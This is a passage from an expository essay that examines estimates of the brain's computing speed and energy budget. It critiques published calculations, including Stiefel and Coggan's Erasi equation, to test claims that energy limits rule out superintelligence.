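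3.9 × 10^20 ATP a minute ÷ 60 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 ATP a second

6.5 × 10^18 ÷ 1.9 × 10^10 neurons ≈ 3.4 × 10^8 ATP per neuron a second

3.4 × 10^8 ÷ 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike ≈ 0.16 spikes a second

An average neuron could then fire only once every six seconds. This figure is sensitive to error because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If maintaining resting potentials took 10 per cent less energy than Lennie thought, the energy left for spikes would rise by a third. When he changed several assumptions at once, all so that spikes used less energy, the rate rose to 0.94 a second. *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2017) puts the rate at about 1.2 a second for the cortex of a waking person, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats.

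These averages are far below the firing rates of active neurons. In monkeys performing a task, neurons can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. Lennie treated ten spikes in a fifth of a second, a rate of 50 a second, as a strong signal. At an average of 0.16 spikes a second, the energy supply can support such a signal in only one neuron in 312 (50 divided by 0.16), and only if all the others are silent. The visual cortex can draw on extra energy when the eyes have a lot to look at, and he estimated that between one in 63 and one in 25 of its neurons could then be active. Attwell and Laughlin's limit for rodents was higher, at 15 per cent of neurons.

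People still use most of their brains over time, because different neurons are active at different moments. Keeping most neurons silent also wastes little capacity, since a group of 1,000 neurons with only ten active at a time can still form about 2.6 × 10^23 different patterns, far more than a brain could use in a lifetime. Researchers call this sparse coding, and the more energy a spike uses compared with silence, the sparser the most energy-efficient code becomes. Lennie also suggested that limited energy helps explain why people can attend to only a few things at once. He calculated that if 3 per cent of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

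The energy budget also rules out some assumptions behind older estimates of the brain's speed. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second for each connection. If a calculation means the arrival of a spike, every neuron would have to fire about 200 times a second. The cortex normally uses about 9 watts, or 44 per cent of the brain's energy. Lennie calculated that it would need 79 times as much if its neurons averaged 100 spikes a second, so at 200 spikes a second it would need around 1,400 watts. Even an average of 13 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

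### Why estimates of the brain's speed differ a millionfold

Carlsmith's study of 2020 used the low firing rates. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s a machine would need to match the brain at its tasks. He relied most on what he called the mechanistic method, which asks how much computation it takes to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The calculation starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each arrival gives

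10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s at the low end

10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s at the high end

Carlsmith's functional method takes an estimate for the retina, as Moravec did, or for the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He gave it less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. The limit method uses the laws of physics to calculate the most computing that 20 watts could support. The communication method is an attempt to infer the brain's computing capacity from how much information its parts can exchange, but he discussed it only briefly.

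Carlsmith found the mechanistic range plausible and thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent. These probabilities are measures of his own confidence, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. It is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary, so his estimates are little guide to the smallest machine that could do the job.

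All of them assume the right program, enough memory and fast enough access to data. Producing the program may take much more computing than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A machine able to run a program with human abilities might therefore have far too little computing power to create one.

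In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers had estimated that the brain performs at least about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's 10^15, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely in this century.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume a single neuron does. Carlsmith's basic calculation counts a few operations each time a spike reaches a synapse and none otherwise. Dettmers compared each neuron to a whole convolutional network, a program that recognises images by passing small filters over them and combining the results in layers. He did so because of how dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, behave. If enough charge builds up in one branch, that branch can produce its own spike, which amplifies signals in neighbouring branches and may make the whole cell fire. Neuroscientists had known of these dendritic spikes for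 some years, but according to Dettmers, recordings from tiny clamps attached to the branches first showed in 2013 that the spikes matter for processing information. He called his total a lower bound because he had left out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron responds.

Dendritic spikes are real, and a count that treats the neuron as a simple switch leaves them out. But some of Dettmers's starting numbers are doubtful. He assumed the average neuron fires about 200 times a second, more than a hundred times the rate Yu and colleagues calculated. He also put the number of synapses in the adult brain at about 10 trillion, but multiplying his own figures for neurons and synapses per neuron gives more than a hundred times that.

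It is also unclear how much of a neuron's detail a machine would have to reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich, who made that estimate, devised a simpler model that reproduces much of the same firing behaviour with 13 FLOP. The simpler model is enough if only the timing of the spikes matters, but may not be enough if dendrites do much of the computing. Carlsmith found arguments for estimates above and below his range, and thought the arguments for lower ones were stronger.

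On paper, a data centre could now match even Dettmers's figure for the brain. If all of the Abilene data centre's 824 megawatts went to B200 chips running at their advertised speed, they would perform about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Real programs would run much slower than that, and the chips could not work together as closely as neurons do, but a lack of raw computing power would no longer be the obvious obstacle.

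### The physical ceiling

Carlsmith's limit method relies on a result by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. In 1961 Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after someone resets it to 0 it has only one. Physics doesn't allow that loss of disorder to happen for free, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. The least energy this takes is Landauer's bound. It equals Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to

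1.38 × 10^-23 J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 J per bit

20 W ÷ 3.0 × 10^-21 J ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 bits erased a second

In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg (2016) put the ceiling at 1.6 × 10^22 bits erased per second. He used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is too low by a factor of about 2.3. With the correct value, a brain with 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron could erase about 8 million bits a second per synapse, rather than his 20 million.

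The correction strengthens Sandberg's point. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, so a computer limited to 20 watts at body temperature could erase only about seven bits per operation. Ordinary chips erase more than that whenever they multiply numbers of several digits. No conventional computer, however well engineered, could therefore simulate every synapse in that detail on the brain's power. Izhikevich's simpler model would allow about 650 erased bits per operation.

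If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a machine running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more than this, though he did not consider the method airtight. The bound applies only to steps that erase information, and a computer can in principle avoid many of them by working reversibly, keeping enough information in each result to recover the inputs. A FLOP count also describes the work of a computer that imitates the brain, not steps the brain itself performs.

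The same distinction applies to Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 operations a second. By Lennie's figures, the whole brain uses about 1.3 × 10^20 molecules of ATP a second, so each molecule would have to power about eight operations. A cell can't divide one molecule of ATP among eight separate steps, so the brain is not carrying out 10^21 separate steps a second. The estimate could still be right about how much computing it would take to imitate the brain.

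How close the brain comes to Landauer's bound depends on what counts as a step of computation. A molecule of ATP yields about 10^-19 joules, so one spike, which uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules by Lennie's estimate, takes about 2.4 × 10^-10 joules, or 80 billion times the bound. The physicists Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a simple model neuron loses roughly one bit of information with each spike. Sandberg used this result to treat a spike as a single yes-or-no decision, which puts the brain's energy use about eleven orders of magnitude above the bound. Levy and Calvert compared the bits a neuron computes with the energy it uses for computing alone, and found a gap of about eight orders of magnitude. By either measure, physics allows computing that is far more energy-efficient than the brain's.

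### Whether engineers can use the room

Jacob Cannell, who thought that existing hardware could already run brain-sized networks, argued in 2022 that most of this room is out of reach in practice. Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, ignoring all other requirements. A useful computer needs more energy to protect its bits from random heat and to move them from place to place. In Cannell's model, the energy needed to move a bit grows with the distance, and in a large network moving bits takes more energy than the arithmetic.

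The most efficient design then keeps memory and processing together. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the incoming signal, whereas a graphics processor has to fetch connection strengths from separate memory. Cannell estimated that avoiding this fetching gives the brain's layout an advantage of roughly 10,000 times, though chips can recover much of it by reusing each fetched value in many calculations. He therefore expected efficient AI hardware to become more like the brain. Levy and Calvert's finding that communication uses most of the energy in the cortex is consistent with his argument.

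Cannell's critics asked whether the energy needed to move bits is set by a law of nature or by present wiring. One pointed out that an Ethernet cable carries ten billion bits a second over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end, much less than his model implied at the cable's voltage. Cannell replied that his model correctly predicted the capacitance of an ordinary wire, the charge it holds per volt. That supports the model for wires that a computer charges and discharges for every bit, but it doesn't show that light, or a circuit that recovers its charge, must use as much energy. Another critic noted that representing a bit reliably takes a lot of energy, but that a machine need not turn all of it into heat when it erases the bit.

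Some of the brain's limits are clearly specific to living cells. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes calculations by Laughlin, one of the two neuroscientists behind the 2001 budget, and his collaborators. Neurons produce spikes with ion channels, proteins that open and close like valves and sometimes open by accident because of heat. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Below a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, one can set off a false spike, so axons cannot be much thinner than the smallest ones in the cortex. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. Chips have no ion channels, and their wires are already far thinner than any axon. Transistors also have noise problems, but at much smaller sizes.

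A separate objection is that even if the brain is close to the best possible device for running its own kind of network, a different procedure might do the same work with fewer operations. In the time a brain takes to recognise an image in about 100 steps, a chip running at a billion cycles a second can take 100 million, and evolution could never have tried procedures that need that many. Sandberg similarly concluded that other systems might do the same tasks with far less energy. Cannell doubted that any conventional computer could do everything a brain does on several orders of magnitude less energy, and nobody has shown whether he is right.

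Cannell thought the answer mattered because it affects how suddenly machines could pass human ability. If practical hardware could become a million times more efficient than the brain, engineers who matched the brain could still double their hardware's efficiency about twenty times. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the current rate, and much less if machines designed the hardware. If the brain is already close to the practical limit, matching it would use up most of the possible gains. Progress in efficiency would then slow just as machines became able to contribute to it, and an intelligence explosion that depended on better chips would soon run out of improvements.

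That would make a sudden takeoff less likely, but it would not keep machines at the human level. A brain is limited to the energy its owner can get from food, while the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used a thousand times as much energy as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, would cost about $17,500 a year to power. At ten thousand times, the bill would be about $175,000, comparable to the salary of a well-paid engineer, and at a billion times it would be $17.5 billion. Cannell and one of his sharpest critics agreed that a thousandfold gap in efficiency would not stop anyone from building such a machine and that a billionfold gap would.

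## 2015 to 2023: The energy argument against superintelligence

Energy is a more serious obstacle the further machines fall short of the brain's efficiency. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss put the gap at a factor of a trillion, and in 2023 Stiefel and Coggan put it at 27 trillion. Both figures depend mainly on how much computing the machine is assumed to do, and very little on how many watts the brain uses.

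### Krauss's ten terawatts

The website Edge asked scientists and writers in 2015 what they thought about machines that think. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, answered that thinking computers would need an architecture very unlike that of existing machines and were unlikely to compete with consciousness soon. He supported this with a short calculation. With the electronics of the day, he wrote, a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, or 10^13 watts, which was within a factor of two of humanity's entire power use. He put the brain at 10 watts:

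10^13 W ÷ 10 W = 10^12, or about 40 doublings

40 doublings × 3 years = 120 years

The three years were his estimate of how long computing per watt had taken to double over the previous decade. He thought 40 such doublings were extremely unlikely unless computers changed the way they compute, because each doubling requires a fairly radical change in technology. Apart from this obstacle, he could imagine nothing that would in principle prevent a truly self-aware machine, so he claimed only that such machines are not near.

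The arithmetic is correct, but 120 years is the time until a computer matches the brain's power use, and a thinking machine could be worth building long before it ran on 10 watts. A gigawatt, roughly the capacity of the largest present data centre, could run Krauss's machine after a ten-thousandfold improvement in efficiency, which would take about 13 doublings, or 40 years at his pace. The date therefore depends on how much electricity a buyer will pay for as well as on progress in chips. It depends even more on the 10-terawatt figure, which Krauss did not explain.

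### Sandberg's reply

In 2016 Sandberg tried to recover the missing assumption. He estimated that the world's computers used 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation on average, and asked how much computing 10 terawatts would buy:

10^13 W ÷ 2.5 × 10^-8 J = 4 × 10^20 operations a second

With graphics processors, which he put at one nanojoule per operation, the answer rose to 10^22. Both numbers are higher than most estimates of the brain's speed; the median of those AI Impacts had collected was 10^18. Sandberg found only one estimate of similar size, and it counted computing elements far smaller than neurons, possibly single protein molecules. He pointed out that if the brain performed 10^22 operations a second, a graphics processor of the time would equal a hundred-billionth of a brain. Such processors could already transcribe speech fairly well, and he thought speech must take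 up a larger share of the brain than that.

Sandberg's average of 25 nanojoules seems to be wrong, because it assumes that the world's computers draw 2.5 terawatts. In an earlier blog post, he wrote that general-purpose computing used about one petawatt-hour (10^15 watt-hours) of electricity a year, out of more than 22 produced worldwide. One petawatt-hour a year is a steady 0.11 terawatts, while 22 come to 2.5 terawatts, so he appears to have assigned all the world's electricity to computers. The corrected average is about 1.1 nanojoules, at which 10 terawatts would support about 9 × 10^21 operations a second. The correction strengthens his objection, since it makes the brain Krauss had in mind even faster.

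A lower estimate of the brain's computing speed shortens the wait considerably. Carlsmith later thought 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain. The most efficient graphics card that Sandberg mentioned, Nvidia's Titan X, used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP, so computing at that speed would take 40 kilowatts. That is 4,000 times Krauss's 10 watts, a gap of 12 doublings instead of 40. Even those doublings wouldn't be necessary, because 40 kilowatts cost about $35,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

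Sandberg also disputed the pace. He cited Koomey's law, by which the number of computations per joule doubles every 1.57 years, so 40 doublings would take 63 years. But that rate is an average over the whole history of computers, and Krauss was describing the most recent decade. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, a re-analysis by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey of his own data, shows that efficiency at peak output doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. Figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 followed the same trend. At that pace 40 doublings take 104 years, so Krauss was closer to the measured rate than Sandberg. AI chips have since improved faster. The B200 of 2024 performs about 90 times as many operations per joule as the Titan X of 2015, though partly because it works with numbers with fewer bits.

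Sandberg's most important objection, which does not depend on any rate of progress, was that it is a mistake to assume a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. His example was sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 100-watt processor that took as long as 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule. The person takes seconds to read each item, hold it in mind and act on it, whereas the computer stores the items compactly and compares them directly. Sandberg had no doubt that someone could wire up neurons to sort a list quickly, but human thought takes place at a higher and more general level of the brain, where every step is slow and involves a great many cells.

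Sorting is an easy case, like multiplication, but Sandberg also offered harder ones from machine learning. One program had learned in 85 minutes to complete analogies, using 1.6 billion snippets of text, and he noted that children take years. The comparison is unfair to children, who learn much else in those years and see far less text. Still, completing analogies is closer to ordinary thinking than sorting is, and the program did it without imitating neurons.

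He concluded that the energy a brain uses is "merely a proof of existence". It shows that a system that efficient is possible, but sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for other designs. He admitted that nobody could say how much computing human-like thought needs until someone understood intelligence. In the blog post he applied the same reasoning to the singularity, arguing that superintelligence could have modest energy needs if it is mostly a matter of clever insights. He added that nobody knows how much searching it would take to find those insights.

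Krauss has remained sceptical about AI for other reasons. In an interview reported in Blaze Media's *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'* (2025), he said that artificial general intelligence was still a long way off. He complained that chatbots regurgitate what they find online and worried about wealth becoming concentrated in a few companies, but he did not mention energy in the reported remarks.

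### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Because Stiefel and Coggan distrusted FLOP/s as a measure of the brain, they compared the electricity used to simulate brain tissue with the power that living tissue needs. Their example was the Blue Brain simulation of ten million neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours per simulated second. They assumed that the power would grow in proportion to the number of neurons:

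270 kW × 10 = 2.7 MW for a mouse brain of 10^8 neurons

2.7 MW × 1,000 = 2.7 GW for a human brain of 10^11 neurons

From this they estimated that a brain, which runs on 12 watts, is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as the computer. The computer also ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain and would need about 30,000 times as much hardware to keep up, so they multiplied the efficiency ratio by 30,000 to get 2.7 × 10^13. They regarded this as an underestimate because the simulation left out much of what happens inside cells, such as changes in the shape of proteins and some of the processing in dendrites.

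Their formula for the power a superintelligence would draw is the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(superintelligence) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the brain's 12 watts, and f is the efficiency ratio of 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of human brains that the machine has to match. Stiefel and Coggan set it at eight billion, the whole population of the world, because people achieve things together that none could achieve alone. The last factor, s, is the margin by which the machine has to win. They chose 3 because a superintelligence is supposed to stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. They also calculated a more optimistic case, in which the machine has to surpass only one person:

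12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 W

Power stations in the United States had a total capacity of about 1.2 × 10^12 watts in 2022. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support, puts humanity's total power use at 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10^26 watts. On these figures, surpassing one person would take nearly 50 times all the power people use, and surpassing everyone would take 2 per cent of the Sun's output. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that a superintelligence cannot emerge without radical advances in engineering. They invited readers to try other values but argued that any reasonable ones would give a result orders of magnitude above a large industrial nation's consumption.

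Stiefel and Coggan doubted that the best-known alternatives to ordinary chips would help. Quantum computers were still too small. Optical links might carry data for as little as 0.3 trillionths of a joule per bit, but would not reduce the energy used by the computation itself. Since brains and chips both spend much of their energy on moving data, more efficient links would save more than this suggests, though no plausible saving of that kind could make up for a factor of 10^13. Stiefel and Coggan had more hope for machines made of organic molecules, or for brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They added that general intelligence was a niche within AI research and, like nuclear weapons, would not appear by accident. Calling it a niche was already doubtful in 2023, since OpenAI, whose chatbot they discussed, had made general intelligence its declared goal.

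### Checking the equation

The efficiency ratio contains an error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed 9 × 10^8. The paper's own energy figures confirm the smaller number. In the paper, simulating one second of human thought takes 7.7 × 10^13 joules. A brain uses 12 joules in a second, so the ratio is 6.4 × 10^12, but the printed f is 2.7 × 10^13, about four times as much. Correcting the division lowers the results to 1.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^14 watts. The lower result is still 200 times the capacity of all American power stations, so the mistake does not by itself overturn the conclusion.

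The energy requirement also depends on the choice of computer. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5.4 × 10^9 operations per joule, while the supercomputer Frontier managed about 8 × 10^10 by figures in the same paper, or 15 times as many. Stiefel and Coggan also considered a machine that imitates the brain without its precise biological detail. They allowed that it might cut energy use by a factor of a thousand, but said this would reduce the problem without solving it. But using the paper's own numbers, a thousandfold saving and the corrected division together lower the power needed to surpass one person to 2.4 × 10^11 watts, a fifth of American capacity. Such a machine would be absurdly expensive, but its power requirement would no longer be orders of magnitude beyond what an industrial nation can supply.

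A preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how easily the result changes even when the simulation stays the same. In the preprint, Stiefel and Coggan assumed that 1 per cent of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend 10 per cent of their lives doing so, which gave a G of eight million instead of eight billion. They also used a slowdown of 300,000, ten times too large for a simulation that takes eight hours to model one second. The smaller G and larger slowdown together gave 7.8 × 10^22 watts, a hundredth of the published result. For surpassing one person, the preprint included the thousandfold saving and arrived at about 10^13 watts, also roughly a hundredth of the published figure.

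The brain's own power use has no effect on the answer. To find f, one divides the power of a machine that does the work of one brain by the power of the brain, and the equation then multiplies by the power of the brain again:

E(brain) × (machine power for one brain ÷ E(brain)) × G × s = machine power for one brain × G × s

The calculation depends on the machine's power, which equals the number of operations it must do each second divided by the number it can do per joule. The brain's 12 or 20 watts make the comparison striking, but if human brains ran on 1,000 watts, f would be smaller and a superintelligence would need the same amount of electricity.

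One can therefore rework the equation with other estimates of both, such as Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. For the chip, 10^12 operations per joule is a fair round figure. It is a little under half of what Nvidia advertises for the B200, and Sharma adopts the same value for 2026 to allow for cooling, data movement and idle time:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 1,000 W for one brain

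1,000 W × 3 = 3 kW to exceed one brain threefold

1,000 W × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 2.4 × 10^13 W, or 24 TW, to exceed eight billion

The table shows the power required under these and other assumptions, with s at 3 throughout. The last three rows are for a chip that does 10^12 operations per joule.

| Assumption | f | To exceed one brain | To exceed eight million | To exceed eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
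| Simulation, as published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^21 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| Simulation, division corrected | 6.8 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| Corrected, with the thousandfold saving | 6.8 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^11 W | 1.9 × 10^18 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^9 W | 2.4 × 10^16 W | 2.4 × 10^19 W |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 8,300 | 3 × 10^5 W | 2.4 × 10^12 W | 2.4 × 10^15 W |
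| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 83 | 3,000 W | 2.4 × 10^10 W | 2.4 × 10^13 W |

The estimates range from the power of one or two electric heaters to a noticeable share of the Sun's output. Sources disagree about the brain's wattage by a factor of about two, and setting s to 2 or 10 doesn't change the results much. But f varies by more than eleven orders of magnitude down the table and G by nearly ten across it, so these two choices determine whether a superintelligence looks feasible to power.

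Better chips explain only a small part of the difference in f. A chip that does 10^12 operations per joule is about 185 times as efficient as the Blue Brain machine. The rest comes from the amount of computing. Simulating a human brain at full speed in Blue Brain's detail would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, about 400 million times Carlsmith's estimate. Even with Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, surpassing one person would still take only 3 gigawatts, about three times the capacity of the largest present data centre.

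The case for a large G is that no single person could design a modern chip or run a country, so a machine that beats one person at everything might still lose to an organisation. But eight billion is far more than this argument justifies. Most people are not working on the same problem, and much of what their brains do is seeing, moving and running a body, which a machine would not have to repeat eight billion times. Stiefel and Coggan define a superintelligence as a system significantly more intelligent than humans, which does not require it to replace all of humanity at once. For the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, the relevant group would be the people who design such machines. If that meant ten thousand engineers, the last row of the table implies 30 megawatts, less than 4 per cent of the capacity of the Abilene data centre.

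The reworked numbers do not show that anyone can build a superintelligence that runs on 3 kilowatts. Like Carlsmith's estimate, they depend on having the right program and leave out the computing needed to train it. They are also still based on the assumption that three times as much computing would put a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Stiefel and Coggan accept this computing-power claim and argue only that the necessary computing is out of reach.

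### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan presume that equal intelligence needs equal computation. They argue that a single neuron does complex processing, so anything that replaces it must turn inputs into outputs in a similarly complex way, and the simplified neurons in most AI programs are inadequate. They also argue that clever algorithms are not truly intelligent because they are not robust, flexible or adaptable.

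The paper's point about neurons applies to a machine that replaces the brain cell by cell, but it doesn't show that a machine has to work that way. A different procedure might produce the same result as a whole circuit without reproducing any of its cells. Engineers can test the paper's claim about algorithms, but the paper makes this difficult by excluding success at limited tasks, such as finding a way through a maze or writing text, as evidence. It is reasonable to say that a good chess program is not a general intelligence, but if every task that a program does using few resources stops counting as a sign of intelligence, no result could contradict the premise. The paper also treats the amount of computation and the complexity of the machine as interchangeable, although a very simple program can perform any number of operations.

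Evolution provides some support for the premise. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that natural selection eliminates organisms that chronically use more energy than they take in. An animal that could think just as well with a thousandth of the neural activity would need less food, so if cells could easily do this, such animals would probably have evolved. This is a reason to expect that no network of cells could do the same thinking with far less energy. It applies less to procedures that cells cannot carry out, some of which Sandberg named. Programmers often train artificial networks with calculations that need information from every part of the network at once, while a synapse can respond only to what reaches it.

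The simulation figures themselves pose a problem for the premise. If a brain carried out the 4 × 10^23 operations a second that a full-speed simulation would need, its 12 watts would leave about 3 × 10^-23 joules for each one, a hundredth of Landauer's bound. Unless nearly all of those operations erased nothing, they are, like Dettmers's 10^21, operations that a computer needs to imitate the brain, not ones that the brain performs. Predicting the path of a thrown ball in fine detail also takes many operations, but that does not mean the ball is computing. The Blue Brain figures therefore show how much computing one way of describing a brain requires, and they may be a very poor guide to how much the brain does.

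Other writers started from the same premise but reached very different totals. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a design study for a space probe with an AI on board, assumed that a human-level AI would need as much power as a simulation of a human brain. Its estimates ranged from 10 to 10^11 watts. A premise that produces estimates ten orders of magnitude apart can't settle whether a machine's power needs could be met. Sandberg had likewise complained that assuming a speed for the brain and then calculating an energy requirement "will give you any answer you want".

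Some people who doubt that advanced AI is near also reject the premise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that AI able to transform the world is very improbable by 2043. But if machines that do human work at human cost do exist by then, it puts the probability above 99 per cent that the reason will be a way of doing the work with far less computation than the brain, on hardware still much less energy-efficient than the brain. Stiefel and Coggan rule out this route, which the paper considers the most likely. The paper also says that the first such machines might be far less efficient than the best possible design, so the saving in computation is not guaranteed.

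### Later simulations and later versions of the claim

Simulations since 2023 have changed the numbers that go into f. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Its programmers divided each neuron into many interacting compartments. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the computer needed about 32 seconds for each second of brain activity, where the Blue Brain run had needed more than eight hours for about the same number of neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the Fugaku simulation. If it kept up that speed throughout, one second of activity took

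7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP

which is about 180 times less than Blue Brain's 4 × 10^19. The two models probably differ in their biological detail, so better programming may not explain the whole reduction. But if Stiefel and Coggan had started from the Fugaku simulation, the amount of computing in their equation would have been about 180 times smaller, and no brain would have changed.

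Feng and colleagues then simulated a network as large as a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on most of the LineShine supercomputer. It ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Stiefel and Coggan had extrapolated that simulating a human brain would take 1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 600 times as much, even at Blue Brain's slow pace. The comparison is loose, because the total amount of computing also depends on how long each simulated second takes to run and how detailed each neuron is.

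The LineShine run also shows why simulations are a poor measure of how much energy computing requires. Feng and colleagues' figures for each node imply that the part of the machine they used could in theory perform about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The simulation achieved about 1 per cent of that. Neurons fire rarely and send their signals to thousands of scattered targets, so the processors spend much of their time exchanging tiny messages. The average message held 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. The program also recalculates many of the connections whenever it needs them, because storing them all would have taken too much memory. A supercomputer uses a great deal of electricity while it waits for data, and a ratio like f includes all of it in the energy needed for thinking.

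None of these simulations can hold a conversation or plan a journey. Feng and colleagues intend theirs for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments, and note that detailed data about real brains remain scarce. A network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain does not have a person's abilities if nobody knows how to connect and adjust it correctly. Such simulations therefore can't yet show the minimum or maximum amount of computation that intelligence needs.

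Published criticism of the Erasi equation is hard to find. Coggan returned to it in the 2026 paper with Chiel and colleagues. They describe it as an estimate of the energy needed to mimic the human brain, given what people know about the brain's computations, and still put that figure orders of magnitude above the energy output of the United States. They also write that the brain's efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP, which may be hard because the brain does not compute digitally. The equation is much easier to defend as a claim about mimicking a brain on current computers than as a limit on superintelligence.

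Stiefel and Coggan accept that superintelligence is possible in principle. They disagree with researchers who believe that machines cannot reach a high level of thought because only living organisms can act on their own behalf. But their claim that an AI takeover will probably never happen "without significant changes in the physics of computation" goes beyond their evidence. Their equation contains no physical limit, only the performance of one computer running one simulation.

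## 2017 to 2026: Whether intelligence lies on one scale

Stiefel and Coggan took their margin of 3 from the sizes of human and chimpanzee brains. That margin makes sense only if chimpanzees, people and machines belong on one scale of intelligence, as they do on Moravec's chart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denied that such a scale exists. He described intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, and concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

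Kelly argued mainly from animals. If intelligence were one quantity, he wrote, people could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, and no scientific evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also pointed out that no living species is more evolved than another, because all have equally long lines of ancestors. That is true, but people can still rank equally evolved animals by how fast they run. A better question is whether an animal or a machine that is good at one kind of thinking tends to be good at the others, because a single scale would then at least be a useful summary.

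The AI researcher François Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in the same year. In its summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He adds that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. He also writes that the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that move (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive on the sea floor for more than a few days.

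Culture matters a great deal. People fifty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today and could not do algebra. But chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn algebra either, so the brain matters too. Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion think intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee" in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Machines can also draw on the culture Chollet describes, since companies train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

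### Better at everything, without a common scale

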